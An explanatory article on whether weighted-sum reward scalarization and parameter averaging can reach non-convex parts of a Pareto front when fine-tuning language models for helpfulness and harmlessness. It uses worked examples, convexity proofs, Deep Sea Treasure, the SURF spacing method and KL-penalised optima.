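# Whether weighted sums and weight averaging can reach the non-convex regions of a Pareto front

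## Pareto fronts, weighted sums and averaged models

A developer who fine-tunes a language model, which means training an existing model further for some purpose, often wants two things that conflict. These are usually helpfulness (the model answers what the user asked) and harmlessness (it does not assist with anything dangerous or abusive). No single balance suits every user. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about harm from AI, found that people's harm ratings depend on their own traits as well as on the prompt. So the developer needs a range of models that covers the whole trade-off.

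Developers usually get such a range in one of two ways. They can train a model on a weighted sum of the two objectives and repeat with different weights. Or they can train one model for each objective and average the two models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Whether either method reaches every trade-off worth having depends partly on the shape of a curve called the Pareto front.

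*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives an example of how the weights change the answer a user sees. Lee, Cho and Park asked a model which animals a person can hunt for fun, using three settings of the weights. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and several others. With equal weights, it gave a shorter list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. Most people would presumably want the middle answer, which a developer with only the two extremes cannot provide.

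### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose every response gets one score for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and higher is better on both. One response dominates another if it scores at least as high on both objectives and higher on at least one. A response is Pareto optimal if no available response dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of score pairs of the Pareto-optimal responses. The same definitions apply to more than two objectives, and to whole models if each model is scored by its averages over many prompts.

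Take three possible responses to one prompt, with helpfulness written first:

- A = (10, 0), which does everything the user asked
- B = (4, 4), which helps with part of it
- C = (0, 10), which is a flat refusal

All three are Pareto optimal, because from best to worst they are A, B, C on helpfulness and C, B, A on harmlessness. A fourth response at (3, 4) would not be Pareto optimal, because B matches it on harmlessness and beats it on helpfulness. A single reward would let a developer rank any two responses, but two rewards give only a partial order, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains. A and B stay unranked until somebody decides how much harmlessness a point of helpfulness is worth.

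B is not an impressive compromise. The straight line from A to C consists of points whose two scores add up to 10, and B's scores add up to only 8, so B lies below the line. It can still be the only response worth having. If a product needs at least 3 on each score, A and C are useless. (For now, think of a model as giving the same response every time. Models that choose between responses at random complicate the picture.)

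Scores from real systems show the same kind of conflict. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives two responses by Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, to a request for a senator's home address. The response that supplied an address scored 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while the refusal scored −0.46 and 15.13, so neither dominates the other. The same is true of another pair in the paper, two refusals with the same ending that scored 1.23 and 1.48 for helpfulness and 12.19 and 9.50 for harmlessness. The paper attributes that disagreement to phrasing. Pareto optimality is defined by scores, and a small gap between two scores may not correspond to anything a user would notice.

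### Convex and non-convex fronts

A set of points is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. A front is a thin curve and almost never meets this definition by itself. A front is therefore called convex if the attainable points, together with every point that is worse than at least one of them, form a convex set.

Two curves from A to C show the difference, with r₁ as helpfulness and r₂ as harmlessness. The quarter circle r₁² + r₂² = 100 bulges up and to the right, through about (7.1, 7.1), and the region beneath it is convex. The curve √r₁ + √r₂ = √10 bends toward the origin, through (2.5, 2.5). If this curve is the front, no model can attain the points between A and C on the straight line joining them, so the region beneath the curve is not convex.

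A convex front bulges towards the good corner of the picture, wherever that corner is. Many textbooks minimise, which can cause confusion. An engineer wants low weight and low cost, for example, so the good corner is at the bottom left. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026), a study of how to design mechanical structures, uses the definition of a convex front given above, but there "worse" means larger, so convex fronts sag towards the bottom left. The sagging curve in the last paragraph would be convex under that convention and is non-convex for anyone who maximises. *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, an MIT lecture by Alfaris, even minimises in one worked example and maximises in the next.

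With a few separate options, such as A, B and C, the filled-in region is a staircase, which is never convex. A more useful test for a single point is whether it lies below a line joining other attainable points. B does, but it would not if it were at (6, 6), even though the region would still be a staircase. A non-convex region of a front is a stretch that lies below such a line, or below a plane when there are three objectives. A front can bulge along most of its length and have a dent somewhere in the middle.

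### Reward models and the KL penalty

In practice the scores come from reward models. In the basic recipe Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developer first trains a language model that can follow users' questions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model.

A reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. In the version that *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) sets out, training minimises

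−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the response that the person preferred, y⁻ the other response, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Under this formula a gap of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Only the gap enters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A score of −30 from one reward model and a score of 15 from another are not in a common currency.

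A developer with two objectives normally trains two reward models. Training one model on both kinds of preference would be simpler, but *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that a mixed reward model does not consistently perform nearly as well as the single-objective ones. The paper suggests that the objectives interfere with each other during joint training.

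Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning then works by trial. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The trouble is that the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model that chases its score may end up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty. The objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is to maximise the average over prompts and responses of

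r(x, y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, often the same model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities for possible responses differ, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

The penalty makes the front less well defined than the A, B, C example suggests. A lower β lets a model move further to increase its reward, so developers who chose different values of β may draw different fronts for the same two rewards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out more generally in *Rewarded soups* that nobody knows the true front in real applications, and that better data, a better algorithm or better settings could improve on the known one. They therefore define the front relative to a training procedure, counting only the models that fine-tuning within that procedure can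 produce. Under this definition, a model can be Pareto optimal among one laboratory's runs and still score lower on both rewards than a model trained elsewhere.

### A weighted sum of rewards

The training algorithm needs one number per response, and the developer has two. A weighted sum, also known as linear scalarization, turns them into one:

r_w = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ are non-negative and add up to 1. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes this as the typical approach to aligning a language model with several preferences at once. The running example gives these totals:

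| Response | Rewards | w = (0.8, 0.2) | w = (0.5, 0.5) | w = (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 2 | 5 | 8 |

B never comes first in the table, and no other weights would put it first, because it lies below the line from A to C.

A Pareto-optimal point is supported if it is best for at least one choice of weights, so A and C are supported and B is unsupported. This definition comes from Bachtler's *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026), which warns that the literature has several conflicting definitions of the term. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes supported points geometrically as lying on the boundary of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the attainable points.

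The weights in w are hard to interpret without knowing the scales of the two rewards. In the earlier example, supplying the senator's address raises helpfulness by 10.09 points and lowers harmlessness by 45.38, so the refusal scores higher under equal weights. The response with the address scores higher only when the weight on helpfulness exceeds about 0.82. A developer might read w = (0.7, 0.3) as "mostly helpful", but the refusal still scores higher at those weights.

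If one weight is zero, maximising the weighted sum can select a response that is only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other response beats it on every objective at once. A response at (10, −5) would be weakly Pareto optimal because nothing in the example scores above 10 for helpfulness, even though A dominates it. With w = (1, 0) the two responses tie, so nothing in the training objective favours A. De Weer and colleagues note that when both weights are above zero, any response that maximises the sum is Pareto optimal.

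When the developer adds the KL penalty, the training run maximises the average of r_w minus β times the divergence. Because the weights add up to 1, subtracting the penalty once from the weighted sum gives the same total as subtracting it from each reward before weighting. The choice does affect how the front is plotted, since the axes can show the rewards alone or the rewards net of the penalty. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) puts the penalty inside each objective. It also compares w to a dial that moves a point along the front, though under the paper's assumptions the front is convex.

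Each setting of the weight w needs its own training run, which produces a separate model. Lee and colleagues used eleven settings to cover the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness with LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The runs took about 102 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

### A weighted average of parameters

Averaging starts from two specialist models. The developer fine-tunes one copy of a shared starting model on helpfulness only and another copy on harmlessness only. Call their parameters θ₁ and θ₂. The averaged model has the parameters

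θ(λ) = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

with λ between 0 and 1. The formula applies to every parameter separately. If some parameter is 0.30 in one specialist and 0.10 in the other, λ = 0.5 gives it the value 0.20. Setting λ to 1 returns the helpfulness specialist and setting it to 0 returns the other. Rame and colleagues gave the name "rewarded soups" to averages of this kind.

Weight averaging is attractive because it takes less training time. In the same comparison by Lee and colleagues, training the two specialists took 18.5 hours, or about 9.3 hours per run. Each weighted-sum run took about as long, so the saving comes entirely from doing two runs instead of eleven. A developer can then try any number of values of λ without more training, and only has to test the resulting models.

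Averaging rewards and averaging model weights are different operations. Changing the reward weights w changes the training target, and the algorithm then searches for a model that does well on the new target. The averaging coefficient λ is changed after training, without any further search. Lee and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that the intermediate trade-offs come from a rule for combining finished models and that no training run optimises them. Setting λ = 0.5 is not guaranteed to give the model that training on w = (0.5, 0.5) would have given.

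"Weights" can mean the multipliers in a weighted sum or the parameters of a network, and notation also varies between papers. Lee and colleagues use w for both the multipliers on rewards and the coefficients on parameters. Rame and colleagues use μ for rewards and λ for parameters, while Bachtler uses λ for the weights in a weighted sum. Below, w denotes the multipliers on rewards and λ denotes the coefficients on parameters.

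A weighted sum can reach a point on the front only if that point is best for some choice of weights w. Whether such weights exist depends only on where the attainable points lie, not on whether they represent models or something else.

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the averaged model's parameters move in a straight line from one specialist to the other, and its scores move from C to A. The path of the scores need not be straight or stay on the front. It could rise above the line from A to C if models that good exist, dip below it and pass close to B, or run through models that are worse than B on both scores. The path can't go beyond the front, but otherwise its shape depends on how the network's behaviour responds when its parameters change. So a developer who knows that no w selects B still doesn't know whether some λ lands near it.

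## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can find

No choice of weights makes a weighted sum select response B. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, then B = (4, 4) totals 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4, A = (10, 0) totals 10w, and C = (0, 10) totals 10(1 − w). The totals for A and C add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5, which is at least one point more than B's total.

The same thing happens to any point below a line joining two others. The midpoint between A and C is (5, 5), which is better than B on both scores, so its total is higher than B's for every w. The midpoint's total is the average of A's and C's totals, so at least one of those two must also have a higher total than B. A developer could obtain (5, 5) on average by serving A to half of the requests and C to the other half, but that is a different kind of model. If B were at (6, 6), it would be above the line and would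 win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Sliding a line across the attainable points

All points with the same weighted total c lie on the straight line w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ = c, which has slope −w₁/w₂. With w = (0.8, 0.2), the slope is −4, so one point of helpfulness is worth four points of harmlessness. Raising c moves the line up and to the right without changing its slope, and the last attainable point it touches maximises the weighted sum.

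With equal weights in the running example, the line passes B when the total is 4 and reaches A and C together at 5. Tilting the line changes whether it touches A or C last, but it always passes B before that last point. On the quarter circle r₁² + r₂² = 100, each tilt gives a different last point. Equal weights select about (7.1, 7.1), and w = (0.8, 0.2) selects about (9.7, 2.4). With three objectives the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, but the argument is the same.

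The picture leads to two exact results. The first is that any option that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto optimal, whatever the shape of the front. If another option dominated it, that option would score at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. Since every weight is positive, its weighted sum would also be higher, which contradicts the first option having the highest sum.

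The converse requires convexity. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) gives the standard theorem that, in a convex problem, every Pareto-optimal solution maximises the weighted sum for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. The paper uses minimisation, but the result is the same. The proof follows.

1. Take a Pareto-optimal point p, and let D be the set of all points that beat p on every objective. With two objectives, D is the open quadrant above and to the right of p.
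2. D contains no attainable point, because such a point would dominate p. Both D and the attainable set are convex.
3. Two convex sets that do not overlap always have a hyperplane between them. So there are weights w, not all zero, and a number c such that every attainable point totals at most c and every point in D totals at least c.
4. None of these weights can be negative. D extends without limit in the direction of each objective, so a negative weight would push some totals in D below c.
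5. D has points arbitrarily close to p, so p totals at least c. But p is attainable, so it also totals at most c. Its total is therefore exactly c, the highest that any attainable point has.

Dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to 1. The argument still works even if only the filled-in region is convex, because filling in the region adds no points to D.

This result is not new, and Jiang and colleagues cite the textbooks by Ehrgott and Miettinen for their version of it. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) already described it as well known that weighted sums find points on all parts of a Pareto curve only when the curve is convex, and gave a geometrical argument for why. This requirement applies to continuous curves. When there are only a few separate options, weighted sums can sometimes find all of them, as they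 would if B were at (6, 6).

### Zero weights and flat stretches

The first result requires strictly positive weights, while the second guarantees only non-negative ones. This difference matters at the end of the quarter circle, A = (10, 0). A is Pareto optimal, but the curve is vertical there, so the sliding line must be vertical too and only w = (1, 0) selects A exactly. Starting from A, giving up 0.01 points of helpfulness gains about 0.45 points of harmlessness, and the gain per point given up grows without limit as the sacrifice shrinks. Any positive weight on harmlessness, however small, therefore moves the optimum away from A. In 1968, Geoffrion introduced the term proper efficiency for Pareto-optimal points where such ratios stay bounded. In a convex problem, these are exactly the points that strictly positive weights can select.

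In practice the developer loses very little from this. With w = (0.99, 0.01), the best point on the quarter circle is about (9.999, 0.1), which is almost the same as A. The small positive weight also breaks the tie between A and the dominated response (10, −5), because their weighted sums are 9.9 and 9.85.

A sweep can also miss supported points where the front is flat. Suppose the front were the straight line from A to C. Under equal weights, every point on it would total 5 and tie for best, so every point would be supported. Any other weights would select one of the ends. The developer therefore couldn't use w to choose between the points, and a sweep would return the two ends and perhaps one arbitrary point in between.

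### What gradient training does in a non-convex region

The argument so far assumes that training finds the highest total. Real training makes many small changes, each in a direction that raises the total, so a run might seem able to settle in a non-convex region before reaching the highest total.

Take the inward-bending curve √r₁ + √r₂ = √10. Let t be the position along it, from C at t = 0 to A at t = 1. The scores are then r₁ = 10t² and r₂ = 10(1 − t)², and the weighted total is

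S(t) = 10wt² + 10(1 − w)(1 − t)²

The weighted total has slope 20(t − (1 − w)), which is zero at t = 1 − w. Each point between the ends of the curve is therefore stationary for some w, which is the condition gradient methods search for. But the second derivative is 20, so the stationary point has the lowest weighted total on the front. With equal weights, that point is (2.5, 2.5), where the weighted total is 2.5, compared with 5 at either end.

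A run that starts exactly at this point does not move along the front, but any small push moves it away. If each update changes t by 0.01 times the slope, the distance from the stationary point grows by 20% per update. A run that starts at t = 0.51 reaches A after 22 updates, and one that starts at t = 0.49 reaches C after the same number. A run that stops early could finish between A and C, but its final position would depend on the stopping time as well as on w.

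The starting point also affects which end training reaches. At w = 0.3, C totals 7 and A totals 3, but a run that starts at t = 0.9 still climbs to A, because the total is lowest at t = 0.7 and the run starts on A's side of that point. This matters for developers who save time by starting each run from the model trained with the previous weight. If the sweep begins at A and lowers w gradually, the slope at A stays positive until w reaches zero, so the sweep would keep returning A even after C had the higher total.

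The example assumes that small changes in parameters move the model along the front, which may be false for a large network. If a model like B were surrounded in parameter space by worse models, a training run could get stuck there, and the developer would get an unsupported point by luck, even though the weighted sum would still rank A or C above it.

### Deep Sea Treasure

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) studied the problem in reinforcement learning in *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts*. A small deterministic game called Deep Sea Treasure has since become a common benchmark for methods with several objectives. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) describe its rules in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid of 10 by 11 cells, of which it can visit 60, and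 moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right. Each step lowers the time objective by one point. The treasure objective stays at zero until the submarine reaches a treasure, when it receives that treasure's value and the game ends.

The objectives conflict because the more valuable treasures tend to be deeper and take longer to reach. Cassimon and colleagues prove that a route that bumps into a wall is worse than the same route without the bump, and that running out of time is worse than finding some treasure. Therefore, only direct routes to treasures can be on the front.

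The treasure values determine which of these routes a weighted sum can find, and those values differ between publications. A smaller version with four treasures and made-up values shows how to check. In this version, w is the weight on treasure and 1 − w is the weight on time.

| Treasure value | Steps needed | Value on the line between the two ends | Total at w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
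| 20 | 4 | 37 | −1.6 |
| 40 | 8 | 73 | −3.2 |
| 100 | 11 | 100 | 0.1 |

All four routes are Pareto optimal, since more treasure always takes more steps. The middle two are far below the line between the nearest and the farthest treasure, so no weights select them. For w above 0.1 the best route goes to the treasure worth 100, and for w below 0.1 it goes to the one worth 10. If the submarine had time for eight steps but not eleven, it should go to the treasure worth 40, but the sweep would never find that route.

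If the middle values are changed to 50 and 85, they lie above the line. Each extra step then adds less treasure than the one before, and all four routes become supported, although the map and the rules are the same. Cassimon and colleagues report that Mossalam and colleagues made a similar change to the real benchmark, choosing treasure values that make the problem convex. A success for weighted sums on "Deep Sea Treasure" therefore means little unless we know which values the experiment used and whether the submarine could act at random.

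### Jumps and uneven spacing in a weight sweep

In a sweep over w, the sign of an unsupported stretch is a jump. The trained models stay near one trade-off while w changes, then move abruptly to a distant one. Jiang and colleagues give a clean demonstration on two standard non-convex test fronts. They tried 16 evenly spaced weights on each and searched for the best point almost exactly, so that poor training could not be the cause. Both sweeps returned only the two ends of the front. (One of the fronts is a quarter circle, which is non-convex there because the objectives are costs to minimise.)

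A sweep can also leave large gaps on a convex front, where every point is supported, because evenly spaced weights need not produce evenly spaced models. Alfaris lists this and the missing non-convex parts as separate drawbacks of weighted sums. In the lecture's convex example, the gaps between 17 weighted-sum solutions had a variance of 0.0266, compared with 0.000023 for a method designed to space solutions evenly. In a non-convex example, the weighted sum returned 15 solutions, none of them dominated. A developer who checked those solutions one by one would not discover that the set leaves out part of the front.

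Trying more weights can fill gaps caused by uneven spacing, but it can't find points in an unsupported stretch. On the quarter circle (maximising again), w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 select points 3.9 apart, while w = 0.49 and w = 0.51 select points 0.4 apart. In the running example, both pairs of weights select C and A, which are 14.1 apart. A gap that stays the same size as the weights on either side get closer is a good reason to suspect a non-convex region. However, a flat stretch or a lack of attainable models in the gap would produce the same pattern, and noisy training runs can hide it.

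### Choosing weights for even spacing

Uneven spacing arises because the best model moves along the front at a changing speed as w changes. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which a single number x between 0 and 1 fixes the trade-off. The costs are (1 − x)² and x², and a factor in the training objective makes the first cost count more heavily. When that factor is 3, the best choice is

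x = 3w / (1 + 2w)

so w = 0.25 already gives x = 0.5, the middle of the front. The first quarter of the weights covers one half of the front, and the other three quarters cover the other half. Of eleven evenly spaced weights, only three land in the first half. Changing the factor changes these numbers without changing the front at all, so two reward models on different scales are enough to cause the problem.

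Their method, SURF (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front), corrects for the speed. Let v(w) be how fast the pair of scores moves as w increases. Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives s(w), the length of front covered so far, and dividing by the total length gives the fraction covered:

Φ(w) = s(w) / s(1)

To get N + 1 evenly spaced models, the developer picks the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. In the example above, the weight for the middle model would be 0.25, not 0.5.

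For a KL-penalised model that has one prompt and a fixed list of responses, Jiang and colleagues derive the speed exactly:

v(w) = (1/β) · √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

The variance is over the model's responses at that w, so the scores change quickly with w where the model is divided between responses that favour different objectives, and barely change once it nearly always gives one kind of response. That would produce the familiar sweep in which most of the models look like one of the two extremes.

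For larger problems nobody knows Φ in advance, so SURF estimates it during training. It first trains a model briefly at each of several evenly spaced weights. It then measures the straight-line distances between neighbouring score pairs, adds them up to estimate Φ, and draws a smooth increasing curve through the estimates. The next round uses weights read off this curve, and each model continues training from where it stopped. To avoid abrupt changes, SURF blends each new estimate of Φ with the old one. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error in Φ shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N². This error remains because a few straight segments can only approximate a curve.

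The table compares SURF with evenly spaced weights on three reinforcement-learning tasks and one language-model task, with the same training budget for both. It gives the ratio of the longest gap to the shortest, which is 1 for even spacing, and the hypervolume, the size of the region that the models dominate relative to a fixed reference point. The scale of the hypervolume differs between tasks.

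| Task | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF | Hypervolume, even weights | Hypervolume, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.16 | 1.45 | 0.00183 | 0.00387 |
| Fishwood (time spent fishing or gathering wood) | 1.75 | 1.12 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| Mountain car (speed against control effort) | 74.96 | 3.75 | 890 | 1,110 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 5.89 | 2.93 | 3.76 | 4.03 |

The most striking result is on Deep Sea Treasure, where better weights alone doubled the hypervolume. The game is usually deterministic, but here the submarine chose its moves at random according to learned probabilities, with a KL penalty for departing from uniformly random moves. Jiang and colleagues show that this setting satisfies their convexity assumption. Evenly spaced weights had produced nearly the same behaviour over much of the sweep, so they missed intermediate supported trade-offs that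 SURF could find. On Fishwood, the even weights already covered the front well, and SURF only made the spacing more even.

The language-model result is weaker evidence. It comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with six weights for the trade-off between summary quality and faithfulness to the post. The hypervolumes were 3.76 ± 0.31 and 4.03 ± 0.35, so the difference is smaller than either standard deviation. The standard deviation of SURF's gap ratio, 5.35, was larger than the ratio itself. These deviations come from ten evaluation batches of 64 prompts, so they do not measure how much retraining the models would change the results. However, a steadier measure of unevenness, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30, which suggests that the spacing improved.

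SURF can't recover unsupported points when it uses a weighted sum. In the running example, every neighbouring pair of models would be identical except the pair on either side of w = 0.5. SURF would move its weights ever closer to 0.5, but each would still produce A or C. Jiang and colleagues also tried the spacing rule with Chebyshev scalarization, another way of combining the objectives, which does select B. The rule evened out the spacing on both of their non-convex fronts. Their convergence proof doesn't cover this case, and they leave extending it to future work.

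## How randomised policies change the shape of the front

So far, each model in the running example has given the same response every time. Suppose instead that a model tosses a fair coin for each request and returns A on heads and C on tails. Its average scores are half of (10, 0) plus half of (0, 10), which is (5, 5), so it beats B on both objectives. More generally, if the model returns A with probability p and C otherwise, its average scores are (10p, 10(1 − p)), which dominate B for any p from 0.4 to 0.6. When the developer allows random choices and judges models by their averages, B is no longer Pareto optimal, so it isn't a drawback that a weighted sum skips it.

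This matters because language models normally do choose at random. A policy, in the sense used here, is a rule that gives each possible response y a probability π(y). Its average score on objective i is

Σ π(y) · rᵢ(y)

which is linear in the probabilities. If one policy scores p and another scores q, a coin that picks the first with probability α scores αp + (1 − α)q. The attainable set therefore contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so it is convex. In the running example it is the triangle with corners A, B and C. Its front is the side from A to C, and B is the corner on the wrong side of it. The theorem for convex problems then applies, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum.

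Averaging over many prompts has nearly the same effect as randomising, even when the model is deterministic. Take ten prompts that each allow responses scored like A, B and C. A deterministic model that answers k of them with A and the rest with C averages (k, 10 − k), which gives eleven evenly spaced points on the line from A to C. With thousands of prompts, the gaps become negligible. So a large dent in a plot of average scores must come from what the network can represent, what training finds, or how the developer draws the plot, not from the scores of the individual responses.

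### Decisions with several steps

The same argument works when a policy makes a sequence of decisions. The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s, the policy picks an action a, and s and a together determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor γ below 1 makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

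Expected rewards are not linear in the action probabilities here, because an early action changes which states come later. They are linear in the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted total of reward i is the sum of μ(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. The proof of convexity has three steps.

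1. An occupancy measure has no negative entries, and it satisfies one balance equation for each state s′: Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a). Here ρ(s′) is the chance of starting in s′, P gives the chance of moving there, and the last sum runs over all states and actions.
2. These conditions are linear, so any weighted average of two occupancy measures satisfies them too.
3. Every μ that satisfies them comes from an actual policy, the one that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μ(s, a′).

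The policy in step 3 is stationary, meaning that its probabilities depend only on the current state, so it doesn't need to store the result of an initial coin toss. Suppose one model always opens with "Sure" and gives instructions, and another always opens with "Sorry" and refuses. A single policy can match a coin toss between them by choosing the opening at random and then continuing as the model that would have written it. Averaging the two models' next-token probabilities equally at every step produces a different policy. After "Sure", half of the probability would come from a model that never writes that opening, and the answer could be confused.

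Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved the convexity result for stationary policies with finitely many states and actions. They wrote that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the attainable set had an irregular shape. They also noted that Feinberg and Shwartz had already shown convexity in 1995 for policies that may change over time, and that the convexity of occupancy measures comes from earlier work on constrained decision problems.

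Their own small example contains a policy in the same position as B. It has two states and two actions, a and b, and γ = 0.5. In the first state, a earns (1, 5) and b earns (5, 1). In the second, a earns (10, 1) and b earns (5, 2). Whatever the action, the next state is equally likely to be either one. Starting from the first state, the four deterministic policies earn these discounted totals:

| Action in first state | Action in second state | Expected totals |
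|---|---|---|
| a | b | (4, 8.5) |
| a | a | (6.5, 8) |
| b | b | (10, 2.5) |
| b | a | (12.5, 2) |

None of these four policies dominates another. But (10, 2.5) lies below the line from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2), so it does not maximise a weighted sum for any choice of weights. A policy that takes b two thirds of the time in the first state and always takes a in the second earns (10.5, 4), which beats (10, 2.5) on both objectives.

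### Many policies at one weight

A convex front can still have flat stretches, where many policies tie at one weight. The front in the example consists of two straight pieces, from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) and from there to (12.5, 2). If w is the weight on the first objective, the weighted sum is highest at (4, 8.5) when w is below 1/6, at (6.5, 8) when w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and at (12.5, 2) when w is above 1/2. The points between the last two are optimal only when w is 1/2.

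Such ties are normal in problems of this kind. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that any mixture of optimal deterministic policies is also optimal. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the front is piecewise linear when the objectives are long-run averages instead of discounted totals. When a sweep skips a straight piece of the front, a developer who has the policies at both ends of that piece can choose between them at random to fill the gap without further training.

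Lu and colleagues propose adding a bonus for randomness to every objective. They use the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus curves the straight pieces outwards, so each positive weight has one best point, and that point moves continuously as the weight changes. However, training no longer optimises quite the original objectives. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they tried bonuses of strength 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8. Stronger bonuses made training faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance began to fall.

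### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers who fine-tune language models usually have a term of this kind already, because the KL penalty curves the front in the same way. (With a uniform reference model, it equals an entropy bonus up to a constant.) For one prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised weighted reward is

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( (w r₁(y) + (1 − w) r₂(y)) / β ) / Z_w

where Z_w makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute π_w into the training objective. For any policy π, the objective equals

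β log Z_w − β · KL( π ‖ π_w )

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is zero when π = π_w and positive otherwise, so π_w is the only optimum. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for any number of objectives. Its method trains one language model to take the weights as an input.

Setting w to 1 or 0 gives the two ideal specialists, π₁ and π₂. The formula makes π_w proportional to π₁ʷ · π₂¹⁻ʷ, a geometric average of the specialists' probabilities. Choosing between the specialists by coin toss gives the ordinary average, so the two methods generally produce different policies.

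Now count the penalty inside each objective, so that a policy scores

Jᵢ(π) = Σ π(y) · rᵢ(y) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The reward term of a mixture is the average of the two policies' reward terms. The divergence of a mixture is at most the average of their divergences, because KL is a convex function of π. So the mixture scores at least the average on both objectives. This makes the filled-in region convex, which is all that the theorem on weighted sums requires. Jiang and colleagues write the penalised objectives in terms of occupancy measures and obtain the same conclusion for multi-step problems, provided that the policy visits every state often enough.

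For example, with a uniform reference over A, B and C and β = 2, a policy that always returns A has a penalty of 2.20, as does one that always returns C. The average of their penalised scores is (2.80, 2.80). A policy that picks A or C with equal probability has a penalty of only 0.81, because its output is closer to uniform, and its penalised score is (4.19, 4.19).

The penalty removes exact ties, but a weak penalty makes the weights hard to use because small changes in them shift the output sharply. In this example, the ratio of A's probability to C's is exp((20w − 10)/β). With β = 2, raising w from 0.28 to 0.72 shifts the output from nine Cs per A to nine As per C. With β = 0.1, the same shift happens between 0.489 and 0.511. A sweep in steps of 0.1 would include only one weight in that range, w = 0.5, and all its other models would return almost only A or almost only C.

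### How a fixed β can produce a dip

A plot of the rewards alone can dip in the middle even when the front is convex. The running example shows this with the same reference model and β = 2. The table includes the policies given by the formula for π_w and a policy that chooses between the two specialists by coin toss.

| Policy | Chances of A, B, C | Rewards | KL divergence | Rewards minus penalty |
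|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (4.67, 4.67) | 0 | (4.67, 4.67) |
| Helpfulness specialist, w = 1 | 0.947, 0.047, 0.006 | (9.65, 0.25) | 0.87 | (7.91, −1.49) |
| Optimum at w = 0.5 | 0.384, 0.233, 0.384 | (4.77, 4.77) | 0.02 | (4.72, 4.72) |
| Harmlessness specialist, w = 0 | 0.006, 0.047, 0.947 | (0.25, 9.65) | 0.87 | (−1.49, 7.91) |
| Coin between specialists | 0.476, 0.047, 0.476 | (4.95, 4.95) | 0.25 | (4.46, 4.46) |

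On a plot of rewards, the w = 0.5 model is at (4.77, 4.77), below the midpoint between the two specialists, which is (4.95, 4.95). Every distribution over the responses is available in this case, so the attainable set is a triangle and the front has no non-convex region, although these three points alone might suggest one.

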